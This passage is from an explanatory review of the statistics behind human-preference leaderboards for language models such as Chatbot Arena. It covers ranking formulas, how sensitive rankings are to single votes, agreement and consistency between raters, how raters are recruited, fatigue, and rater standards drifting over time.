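Oyarhoseini and colleagues then applied a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model's whole confidence interval had to end up above the higher-ranked model's. This took 13 times as many changes on average as swapping the ranks alone. For the models ranked 22nd and 23rd on Chatbot Arena, for example, 2 removals swapped their order, while 19 were needed to separate their intervals in the new order.

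The overall order was much more stable than individual places. Oyarhoseini and colleagues measured it with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that switch. Thirty random reversals changed almost nothing. After the 30 reversals selected by their method to do the most damage, tau on Chatbot Arena was still about 0.985, which means about 15 of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 models had switched.

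Removing every vote involving one well-connected model had a larger effect. On Chatbot Arena, 28 other models changed rank, one by ten places. Oyarhoseini and colleagues see this as a risk when platforms retire models, but retiring a model from new battles is less disruptive because its old votes can stay in the fit.

### Changing the order of the votes or the formula

The order of the votes does not affect a Bradley-Terry fit, but it did affect the scores when organisers updated Elo after every vote. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 votes between two models and replayed the same votes in up to 10,000 different orders. A model that won 60% of the time kept a stable lead. When the win rate was near 50%, scores from a single order could put the wrong model ahead, especially with a large K, the number that sets how far each vote moves the scores.

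If two models are equally strong and K is 32, the gap between their Elo scores fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 75 points. A 51% win rate corresponds to a lead of only 7 points, so the last few dozen votes would largely determine which model finished first.

Boubdir and colleagues found that averaging the scores over at least 100 orders of the votes made them stable. This removes the effect of order but not sampling error. If the weaker model won 510 of the 1,000 votes by chance, averaging over more orders would only make its lead look more certain.

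In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) compared four ranking formulas on 244,978 Chatbot Arena battles between 57 models. Besides Elo and Bradley-Terry, they tested Glicko, which adds a measure of uncertainty to each Elo score, and a Markov chain. In the Markov chain, imaginary walkers move between models, usually towards the winner of a battle, and a model ranks higher the more often they visit it.

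| Formula | Majority orders of three models preserved | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77% | 0.82 |
| Elo | 68% | 0.90 |
| Glicko | 57% | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 0.77 |

For the middle column, Daynauth and colleagues found sets of three models in which the first won most of its battles with the second and the second most of its battles with the third. They then checked whether the ranking kept that order. A low figure isn't always a fault, because hundreds of other votes may justify a ranking that contradicts a 6 to 4 majority.

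The prediction score compares the number of wins a formula predicted in each pairing with the actual number in votes held out from the fit. A perfect match scores 1. Bradley-Terry's low score is puzzling because its best fit makes each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins in the votes used for fitting, so it should come close on held-out votes of the same kind. A difference in how the formulas treated ties, or in the votes held out, could explain the result. The low score is weak support for Daynauth and colleagues' advice to use Glicko on large, uneven datasets.

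In their comparison of whole rankings on Chatbot Arena, Elo and Bradley-Terry had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the same order, while Bradley-Terry and Glicko had 0.81. On a smaller dataset in which every model had about 500 battles, Bradley-Terry's correlation with each of the other three formulas was at least 0.95. The choice of formula therefore matters most when some models have far more votes than others. Elo still depended on the order in which battles were processed, even on the balanced dataset, where two separate averages over 10,000 such orders ranked a pair of models differently.

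### A precise score, a settled rank and a repeatable result

A margin of 5 points around a score means that more votes of the same kind would probably not move the score far. Readers would need separate evidence to conclude that the model's rank is settled too, or that other people with other prompts would agree.

How certain a model's rank is depends on its score's margin of error and on how close its rivals' scores are. With a margin of error of 3 points, the rank is uncertain if five rivals are within 2 points. Even a margin of 20 points is small enough to settle the rank if the nearest rival is 100 points away. For this reason, *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), which analyses a fixed benchmark instead of votes, recommends intervals for ranks rather than for scores.

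Arena's rank spread is a step in that direction, but it uses a separate interval for each model. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, constructed ranges of ranks that, given enough data, should all be correct at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They build one region of uncertainty around all the models' win rates together, and rank one model above another only if the two win rates are not equal anywhere in that region. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains that a separate range is enough to ask whether one model belongs in the top five, but a claim about the order of several models needs ranges that hold jointly. If the votes don't support a strict order, the method leaves some models unranked relative to one another.

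Repeatability is harder to establish, because resampling old votes cannot add new kinds of people or prompts. An organiser can at least account for people who vote many times. *CoArena* (2026), which describes an arena for AI agents that operate computers, groups votes by judge when calculating its intervals and publishes no interval when there are too few judges.

Lee grouped Chatbot Arena votes by prompt and found that this made almost no difference to the standard errors. This is weak evidence that votes are independent, because correlation between votes can't be measured on a prompt with only one vote.

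Even a small influence shared across votes limits how precise an estimate can become, however many votes are collected. If every pair of votes has a correlation of r, then n votes provide as much information as n / (1 + (n - 1) × r) independent ones. With r at 0.001, one of the values Lee considers, 100,000 votes are equivalent to about 990 independent votes, and no number of votes is equivalent to more than 1,000. That correlation would arise if the true win rate varied between crowds of voters with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. If model A beat model B 52% of the time on average across such crowds, about one crowd in ten would prefer B. A million votes from one crowd would measure that crowd's preference very precisely, but another crowd could still prefer the other model.

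## Do people agree with one another and with themselves?

Researchers can measure inter-rater agreement by showing the same two outputs to a second person, and test-retest consistency by showing them to the same person again later. Arena's ordinary battles don't provide these repeat judgments, so researchers have to arrange them separately rather than just collect more votes.

### Experts re-judge old battles

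To check visitors' votes, Chiang and colleagues randomly selected 160 battles that paired GPT-4 Turbo with Llama 2 13B and with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their wording doesn't make clear whether 160 is the total or the number for each pairing. The "experts" who judged these battles were graduate students at UC Berkeley, who were not specialists in every topic. They saw the prompts and answers without the models' names, checked facts with tools such as search engines, and took three to five minutes per battle.

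| Who is compared | GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Visitors and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues thought that the experts disagreed with one another mostly on prompts with no single right answer. They thought visitors disagreed with experts more often because the visitors missed factual errors. With 160 battles per pairing, each figure has a margin of error of about five to seven points, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

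The experts also favoured GPT-4 Turbo over Llama 2 more strongly than visitors did. GPT-4 Turbo won 81.2% of visitors' votes against Llama 2, a lead of about 250 points, while the two experts' choices imply leads of about 370 and 330. One would expect a smaller lead among visitors if some of them had voted without checking.

A year earlier, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had measured agreement on MT-Bench in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Each of the 58 raters compared answers to at least 20 questions, two models at a time. Every question had a follow-up, or second turn.

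| Votes included | First turn | Second turn | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All votes, including ties | 63% | 67% | 33% |
| Decisive votes only | 81% | 82% | 50% |

The lower figures include cases in which one person declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Leaving out ties removes about a third of the data, probably including many of the hardest comparisons. The often-quoted figure of about 80% therefore covers only comparisons in which both people picked a winner.

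Both studies used older models, from GPT-4 down to early systems that often gave poor answers, so many of the choices were easy.

### How much agreement would chance produce?

Suppose two people judge the same 100 battles between a strong model and a weak one. Each picks the strong model 80 times. They both pick it in 70 battles, both pick the weak one in 10, and disagree in the other 20, so their raw agreement is 80%.

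Much of that agreement would occur even if they had no shared view of any particular answer. Two people who each pick the strong model 80% of the time, independently of each other, agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of battles. Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds this level, as a share of the most it could:

kappa = (observed - expected) / (1 - expected) = (0.80 - 0.68) / (1 - 0.68) = 0.375

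A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Kappa depends on how the analyst labels the votes. If the analyst labels the same 100 votes "left" or "right" instead of by model, and the site placed the models at random, each person picks left about half the time. Expected agreement is then 50% and kappa is 0.6. The higher kappa measures agreement beyond what two people would reach by clicking at random, and the lower one measures agreement beyond what they would reach if they knew only which model is usually better.

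Given how often Chatbot Arena visitors and each expert chose GPT-4 Turbo over Llama 2, chance alone would make visitors agree with expert 1 about 75% of the time and with expert 2 about 73%. The actual figures were 72.8% and 77.8%. The chance estimates are rough because ties may be counted differently in the win rates and the agreement figures. Still, they suggest that visitors and experts agreed on this pairing mainly because both usually preferred GPT-4 Turbo. That shared preference is enough to rank the two models, but it is weak evidence that a visitor's vote on a particular pair of answers matches an expert's.

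Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, equals one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It suits arena data because it works with any number of raters and with missing votes, and it can treat a win against a tie as a smaller disagreement than a win against a loss. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports an alpha of 0.478 for 761 MT-Bench comparisons with at least two human votes, well below the conventional threshold of 0.8. The same votes had an "accuracy" of 82.7%, measured as agreement with the majority vote. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, but the accuracy figure is also inflated because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority.

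An alpha threshold of 0.8 makes sense for labels that should be the same whoever assigns them. If people want different things from an answer, alpha can be low even if nobody judged badly.

Chance correction can also mislead when nearly every case gets the same label. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on using people's stated preferences, two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of pairs, but the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%, so kappa was zero. The annotators may have judged well, but with almost no rejections, kappa could not measure whether they would reject the same pairs.

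### Agreement on stronger models

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare work by AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, with a human expert's on tasks from 44 occupations. Graders saw the work without labels and spent over an hour on each comparison, on average. Two graders of the same work agreed 70.8% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. Graders choosing at random among win, loss and tie would agree 56% of the time by that measure.

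Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and alpha less suitable because the scores were ordered from loss to tie to win. However, alpha can account for that order, as it did in Haldar and Hockenmaier's calculation, and a chance-corrected figure would have made the result easier to compare with others.

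Agreement was higher in *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a site where researchers compare AI answers to questions about scientific literature. On 100 questions from each of four broad disciplines, each judged by a second expert with a similar research background, the second expert agreed with the original vote 82% of the time. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.76. The raters had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training, so ordinary visitors may agree less.

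AI judges also agree less when the models they compare are close. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), AI judges agreed 78% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.39. They agreed least on two sizes of the same model, Qwen3 32B and 14B, and most on pairs such as Gemini 3 Pro and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B.

People can agree strongly even when two models have close scores. Each model might win half the battles because one writes clearly better code and the other clearly better letters, and everyone might agree on every battle. Each might also win half because their answers are nearly interchangeable. Bradley-Terry gives the models equal scores in both cases, and only repeated judgements of the same outputs can distinguish them.

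### Asking the same person twice

If a person chooses answer A with probability q each time, the chance that they make the same choice twice is q² + (1 - q)². Someone who picks their favourite 80% of the time repeats their choice only 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the time.

That is the figure in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which tested answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. For each of their own questions, participants compared two answers from the same model, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

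| First judgement | Same side three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Switching to "about the same" counted as a change, so people clicking at random would have scored about 40%. Strong preferences are plausibly more stable, but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance with so few judgements. The overall figure is also uncertain by more than ten points. But the researchers had chosen pairs with substantial differences, so near-identical answers do not explain why people changed their minds so often.

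SciArena's experts were far more consistent. When they re-judged their own examples after at least two weeks, they made the same choice 94% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.91. The experts had training and compared plain-text answers on subjects they knew. The other participants came from an online recruitment site and judged how an answer used their personal details. Some experts may also have remembered their earlier choices. Neither result shows how consistent an untrained visitor to Arena would be.

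Few studies retest people's preferences, which makes SciArena's retest unusually useful. Haldar and Hockenmaier noted that existing benchmarks lacked data on human self-consistency and urged researchers to collect it.

Reversing the order of the outputs makes a retest stricter, because someone who habitually picks the left-hand answer will then contradict themselves. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used this kind of retest for five-point ratings of how similar two answers were, and every repeat was within one point of the first rating. On a preference scale, however, one point can turn a slight preference into a tie.

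### Carelessness, difficulty and taste

People may disagree because someone voted carelessly, because the answers were hard to tell apart, or because they like different things. A single vote from each person isn't enough to determine which of these is the cause.

| Source of disagreement | If the same person judges again | What more votes do |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The choice often changes | Average out random errors |
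| Difficulty | The choice often changes | Reveal a small lead, if there is one |
| Different tastes | The choice usually stays the same | Measure how opinion divides |

Combining a retest with a second rater can separate taste from the other two. Two people with the same tastes should agree with each other about as often as each repeats their own choices. In SciArena, experts repeated their own choices 94% of the time but agreed with each other only 82% of the time. If each expert had a settled favourite in every pair and picked the other answer 3% of the time, they would repeat 94% of their choices. For two such experts to agree only 82% of the time, their favourites would have to differ on about 14% of pairs.

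This estimate ignores ties, and memory could distort it. Experts who remember their earlier votes look more consistent than they are, so the estimate attributes too much of the disagreement to taste. A stable preference can also rest on a mistake, since a reader who believes a false claim will probably believe it again two weeks later.

The humanities and social sciences had the lowest agreement between experts, 78%, and the highest self-consistency, 96%. Healthcare had the highest agreement, 87%, and the lowest self-consistency, 91%. We would expect this pattern if taste mattered more in the humanities, but with 100 questions per discipline it is only suggestive.

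Telling careless raters from hard comparisons requires a task with a known answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* included pairs of identical answers, and raters gave them the top similarity score in 46 of 48 judgements. An arena could include some battles where one answer ignores the question. A visitor who often chooses that answer is probably not reading. An attentive visitor should pass this check even if they struggle with close battles.

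Another test is whether people keep their choice when given a reason to reconsider. When an MT-Bench rater disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's judgement. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Those choices evidently weren't firm, though some people may have deferred to a confident explanation. Asking raters to look again, without giving an argument for either side, would have shown how many would change their minds without being persuaded.

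Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also had three of SciArena's authors review votes from the public. Of the 133 votes they felt able to assess, they judged 73.7% clearly reasonable, 17.3% acceptable but open to dispute, and 9.0% wrong. Counting disagreements alone would have mixed the disputable votes with the wrong ones. However, the reviewers were assessing votes on their own platform, and each vote had only one reviewer.

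Disagreement alone is a poor sign that a voter is careless. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) gave four computer science undergraduates unlimited time to judge answers to broad questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students rated five qualities, including reasoning and writing style. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, ranged from -0.12 to 0.27 across the pairs of models and qualities. Filtering out people who disagreed with the others could have removed any of these four careful students.

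More votes reduce the effect of random carelessness but cannot settle a difference in taste. When the answers are hard to judge, more votes can reveal a small but real difference that each person barely notices. But if most people miss the same factual error, more votes will make the wrong answer's lead look more certain.

### What careless votes do to a ranking

Random votes pull win rates towards 50%. If 10% of decisive votes become coin flips, a true win rate of 64%, equivalent to a 100-point lead, becomes 0.9 × 64% + 5%, or 62.6%, and the lead shrinks to about 90 points. A 400-point lead shrinks to about 327. If every pair is affected equally and has plenty of votes, the ranking stays the same.

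With fewer votes, closely ranked models can swap places by chance. Zhao, Rush and Goyal took about 57,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models, replaced some of the labels with random ones, and tracked three models.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

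At 10% relabelling, Llama 2 13B rose five places and Mistral 7B fell five, while Llama 2 7B did not move. That two models moved in opposite directions suggests chance movement among closely ranked models rather than a bias towards one of them. For a model with the dataset's average of about 1,800 votes, this much relabelling would typically shift the score by about four points, while sampling error already gives it a 95% margin of roughly 16 points. The rank changes are therefore better evidence that mid-table ranks mean little than that careless voters do much damage.

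Oyarhoseini and colleagues found 30 random reversals almost harmless, but these changed only about 0.05% of the same dataset, so the two findings are compatible. Zhao, Rush and Goyal had no estimate of how many real visitors vote carelessly. Their simulation treated all the original votes as correct, although some must have been careless.

### Giving reliable judges more weight

An organiser who knows which votes came from the same person can estimate each judge's reliability along with the models' scores. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add one number per judge to the Bradley-Terry formula:

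P(judge k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(-g(k) × (r(A) - r(B))))

Here r is a model's log-strength and g(k) is judge k's sensitivity to differences in strength. If A leads B by 100 points, a judge with g = 1 chooses A 64% of the time, and a judge with g = 2 chooses A 76% of the time, as if the lead were 200 points. A judge with g near zero chooses almost at random. Sensitive judges have more influence on the fit. Doubling every g and halving every gap between models would leave the predictions unchanged, so Xu and colleagues fix the average of the judges' log-sensitivities at zero.

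In simulations with judges of varying sensitivity, their intervals contained the true scores about 95% of the time. Intervals from an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit contained the true scores less and less often as comparisons accumulated, because they narrowed around slightly wrong scores. Xu and colleagues' tests on real answers used only AI models as judges, each of which can supply thousands of votes. Earlier work applied the idea to crowds of human judges. Crowd-BT, a 2013 model, estimates how often each worker reports the reverse of the true order, and in 2016 Otani and colleagues estimated judges' sensitivity for crowdsourced comparisons of machine translations.

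*BayesJudge* (2026) tested another reliability model partly on human votes, using 303 MT-Bench comparisons with two human labels each. The model predicted one person's label from the other person's label and GPT-4o mini's choices. It was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the next-best method and 65.6% for copying the other person's label. Only a fifth of the comparisons were in the test set, so the lead over the next-best method comes from a few predictions.

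This would be harder to do on Arena, because most visitors vote too rarely for anyone to tell whether they are unreliable or just saw unusual answers. The method also treats consistent minority tastes as unreliability. Suppose most voters like long answers, and one person reliably chooses short ones. Her votes will often contradict the fitted scores, so the method will estimate her sensitivity as near zero and give her votes almost no weight, even though she might make exactly the same choices in a retest. Weighting voters by how often they reject an obviously useless answer in check battles would avoid this, because she would pass those checks as easily as anyone else.

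## Who the raters are, how they tire and how their standards move

Organisers can give some raters more weight than others, but only among the people who took part. They mainly find raters by opening a website to anyone, asking users during ordinary chats, paying a panel, or approaching experts. Each method attracts different people, who usually bring different prompts.

### Visitors who choose themselves

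Arena's unpaid voters get free use of leading models, and some presumably enjoy comparing them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed a log of 1.8 million battles that LMSYS released in August 2024. The log includes the language of each prompt and a scrambled identifier for each voter, but not the voter's age, education or country, so nobody can tell from it how closely the voters resemble the public.

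The languages people write in give a rough idea of who is missing from Arena. In the 1.26 million votes that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, 57% of the prompts were in English, 11% in Chinese and 9% in Russian. Only 1.7% were in Spanish, although Spanish has far more speakers than Russian. Arena probably also misses people whose work is confidential, since they have good reason not to type it into a public website.

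The most active 1% of identifiers accounted for 22% of those votes, or roughly 55 to 70 votes each over 15 months.

### Users asked during a chat

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built into a chat application. Registered users talk to a model of their choice. Occasionally, the application offers a comparison, which users can skip before seeing any answer. If they accept, the model they were already using and one other both reply to their latest message, with neither named. Users choose the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad", and the conversation continues.

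These users have come to get something done, so their prompts are more natural, but the comparison interrupts them and people in a hurry may skip it more often. The current model may also have an advantage, because the user picked it and it wrote the earlier replies. Scale AI adds a term to the Bradley-Terry fit to account for this. To stop popular models from dominating the data, it first lists the pairs that need more votes, then looks for users who are talking to one of the two models.

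Scale AI verifies its users and allows each person one account, so it knows much more about them than can be learned from Arena's public log. Their median age is 31, and only 7.4% are 55 or older. About 89% have a college degree, 57% have an advanced or professional one, and one in twenty stopped at high school, so the leaderboard reflects the preferences of an unusually educated group. Asia accounts for 32% of users, North America 25% and Europe 20%. Voting is less concentrated than on Arena, since people with fewer than 20 battles account for 95% of the total.

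### Paid panels

Payment lets an organiser recruit people who would never visit an AI leaderboard. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a ranking of 28 models by 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. All three authors work for Prolific, the company that supplied the participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that recruitment matters.

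The researchers set targets for 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and paid participants £9 an hour. Participants chose their own topic and had to send at least three messages before voting. An AI monitor warned people who typed single words or pasted the same message repeatedly. Three warnings led to removal, which happened to fewer than 1.6% of participants. The median session lasted about 15 minutes, so pay came to roughly £2.25 per comparison and about £54,000 for the whole dataset.

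The fit gives each model a general score plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, then weights the adjustments by each group's share of the census. Suppose young people prefer model A to model B 60% of the time and older people 42%. On a site where 80% of voters are young, A wins 56% of votes. In a population that is 40% young, A wins 49%, so B leads. But weighting can correct only for recorded characteristics. HUMAINE's weights do not cover education or gender, and a 70-year-old who has signed up for online studies may be more at ease with computers than most people of that age.

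To include more countries, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, also through Prolific at £9 an hour. The task took 70 minutes on average, and participants used a slider to rate up to four answers to each opening prompt. The British and American samples roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender, and separate studies in 33 other countries kept those with the most workers from dominating the sample. All participants spoke English, and the sample was still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

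### Do different groups rank models differently?

Age made the largest difference to model rankings in HUMAINE. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people over 55, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, led among older people in both countries. Older participants also declared ties more often, at 12.5% compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

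Chance explains part of these shifts. Each of the 22 groups supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so a typical model appeared in only 130 to 190 of them. A score based on one group's votes alone would have a margin of error of 50 to 60 points either way. Petrova and colleagues reduce this noise by using everyone else's votes to help estimate each group's scores, but many of the lower-ranked models remained indistinguishable even in the overall ranking. The comparison between age and the other characteristics is more convincing, because the ethnic and political groups were about the same size as the age groups, so chance should have produced shifts at least as large in them.

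Kirk and colleagues found that the rankings of their 21 models varied by region. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. They also found that random samples of 100 people were too noisy to separate the top ten models reliably, so a regional ranking from a small sample may also be unreliable.

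They also ran a more practical test of what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. When American men's ratings decided the choice, other Americans tended to get a model they liked less than the one a representative sample of the same size would have chosen. But no choice suited most people, since even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of getting the top rating when it appeared with three others.

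### Experts

Experts can notice errors that other raters miss, but few are available. *Ideation Arena* (2026), which has researchers compare research ideas written by AI models, ran pilots in biology and physics with four experts in each field. Each expert made about 50 comparisons, some on the same pairs so that the organisers could measure agreement.

With four raters, each person's taste accounts for a quarter of the votes. Two hundred judgements could show that one model is far ahead of another, but they can't represent a whole discipline, and a physicist may know little about other branches of physics. Organisers usually screen experts by credentials, as SciArena did. This excludes the people who most need an explanation they can follow, so a ranking by physicists does not show which model explains physics best to a teenager.

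### Recruitment also chooses the questions

On most of these sites, the people who vote also write the prompts. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 into 400 narrow topics and then into broader categories. About 30% of the prompts were about software development and AI. On SEAL Showdown, coding made up 12.4% of prompts. On HUMAINE, technical help was the main purpose of only 2.4% of conversations, and health was the most common subject. The categories don't match exactly, but that doesn't explain differences this large.

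Such a gap can reverse a result. A model that wins 65% of coding battles and 45% of all others would win 51% overall with Arena's share of coding prompts but 47.5% with Showdown's.

Real rankings change by topic. Jung and colleagues compared the order of models in each category with the overall order. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance, 0.70 for building web pages and 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. Low correlations partly reflect small categories, because noisy rankings correlate less with any other ranking. But MiniMax-M1, 19th overall, came first in mathematics with 138 wins and 30 losses, a result far too strong to be due to chance.

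Some prompts test very little. More than 1,000 were just greetings, yet visitors picked a winner 79% of the time, slightly more often than across all prompts. Jung and colleagues regard these choices as arbitrary, although some visitors may have preferred one reply's tone. Another 205 prompts asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". The greetings and strawberry questions together make up less than 1% of the data, so they could change the order of two nearly tied models but could hardly distort the whole ranking.

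Because people choose their own topics, differences between groups of raters are hard to interpret. In PRISM, older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people did, and women asked more about gender than men. HUMAINE's age gap could therefore reflect different questions as well as different tastes. The same problem affects comparisons between platforms. OpenAI's models ranked lower in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, but PRISM asked many participants to discuss values or controversies and limited answers to about 50 words.

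An organiser who supplies the prompts can separate the effect of who the raters are from the effect of what they ask. In *Finding the Subjective Truth*, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024) used mobile apps to show images made from 282 fixed prompts to 144,292 people in 145 countries. Both researchers work for Rapidata, which sells this service. Africans and young people were overrepresented, but everyone judged the same kinds of picture. The drawback is that the organiser decides what matters, rather than the users.

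### Do raters get tired?

Fatigue means a person's judgement worsens as they keep working and recovers after rest. An organiser cannot detect it from speed alone, because a rater who gets faster may be bored or may have learned the task. The organiser also needs to know whether the judgements got worse.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) reports the most direct test of rater fatigue on AI answers. The researchers knew of no earlier study of time on task in preference rating. They recruited 106 people, who each rated two answers to each of 20 prompts, either as text or as speech. Average ratings stayed level from the first prompt to the last, but the raters sped up. The fitted trend implies that they spent about 44% less time on the last prompt than on the first with text, and about 26% less with speech.

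Broukhim and colleagues attribute the speed to practice and conclude that sessions of up to an hour are viable, but their evidence does not fully support this. A rater who stopped reading and set the sliders near their usual positions would leave the average unchanged, so falling agreement with other raters would be a better sign of fatigue. The only attention check came at the start, when people are least likely to be tired, and 20 text prompts took only about 26 minutes.

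People also speed up when making other kinds of judgement. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people chose which of two social media posts a moderator should review first. They took 31.7 seconds on the first pair and 13.2 seconds on the fifteenth. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), people sorted 50 product reviews into real and fake, and became faster and slightly more accurate as they went. But their accuracy had little room to fall, because they were right only about half the time, as they would be by guessing.

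The longest record comes from paid online workers who labelled pictures. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, followed workers who completed at least 100 tasks, some over several months. Accuracy in describing images went from 97.9% to 96.6%, and accuracy in checking other people's answers went from 88.1% to 89.0%. Workers repeated themselves more, and the share of distinct word pairs in their descriptions fell from 82% to 78%. These workers could stop whenever they liked, and the analysis left out anyone who tired and quit before 100 tasks, so the group looks more stable than workers in general.

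Other evidence is less reassuring. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) cites crowdsourcing research in which quality fell with longer sessions and repetition. It also describes a project labelling the sentiment of Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá text, where agreement between annotators declined visibly from batch to batch. The project's researchers did not investigate why, and later batches may have been harder.

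People can apparently make 15 to 50 short judgements without obvious harm, but nobody has established when careful comparison of long AI answers begins to suffer. This may not matter much for Arena, where most visitors vote only a few times, but it matters more for small panels. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories on six qualities. At the median of 5.2 minutes per pair, that is more than five hours of work each. The median for individual raters ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. To read both stories in 108 seconds, a rater would have to read 500 words a minute and would have no time left to decide. The researchers kept the data of one very fast rater, a professional reader whose pace was steady, though a rater can keep a steady pace without paying attention.

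### What precautions cost

Many precautions against fatigue are based on common sense rather than measurement. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), raters scored no more than 60 answers per session and took breaks between sessions. Each had 620 answers to score, which took at least 11 sessions. The researchers also varied the order in which people saw the answers, which kept tiredness from mainly affecting one model's scores and biasing the ranking, though tired raters' scores still add noise.

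Rapidata limits a session to three comparisons, which together take about 12 seconds, so raters have little time to get tired. However, each person casts only about 15 votes on average, which gives the organiser little evidence of any rater's reliability. The format also could not work for 500-word answers.

Attention checks use up judgements and remove data. Broukhim and colleagues excluded 12 of their 106 participants for preferring a nonsensical answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgements, or 16%, because of failed checks, incomplete pairs or other odd behaviour. When Rapidata asks which image matches a caption better, the first of the two tasks in a session is a check with an obvious answer, so half the tasks contribute nothing to the ranking. Rapidata also makes people who answer too quickly wait five seconds, though this cannot make them look more carefully.

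Hata and colleagues found that a worker's average accuracy on their first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last 10% of their tasks to within 3.4 percentage points on average. To spend less on checks, an organiser could check workers closely at first and less closely later. But the finding comes from tasks with right answers, which preferences don't have.

Repeating a comparison later in the session suits preferences better, but every repeat replaces a new comparison and may show that the rater's preferences are unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on the strong ones. Shorter answers also reduce the burden on raters, which is partly why Kirk and colleagues set a 50-word limit, but a ranking based on 50-word answers can't show which model writes the best long report. Asking people to rank fewer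 outputs at once also reduces reading, but it provides less information than longer rankings.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Raters can also change over months, even if they are never tired when they vote. Chen and colleagues looked for this in blind votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They kept only battles between models that should not have changed, either because they were dated versions that companies promise to keep fixed or because their weights are public. This left 1,260,967 votes on 106 models in 2,231 pairs.

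They then compared votes on the same pair at different dates, using a regression:

chance of "both are bad" = a level for each pair + b × months since May 2023

The level accounts for how good the two models are, so b measures how verdicts on the same two models changed over time. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% across the period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when voters cast 92% of these votes, the share rose by 1.91 points a month.

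The pattern is visible without a regression. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. "Both are bad" votes became more common in all fourteen, and their overall share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

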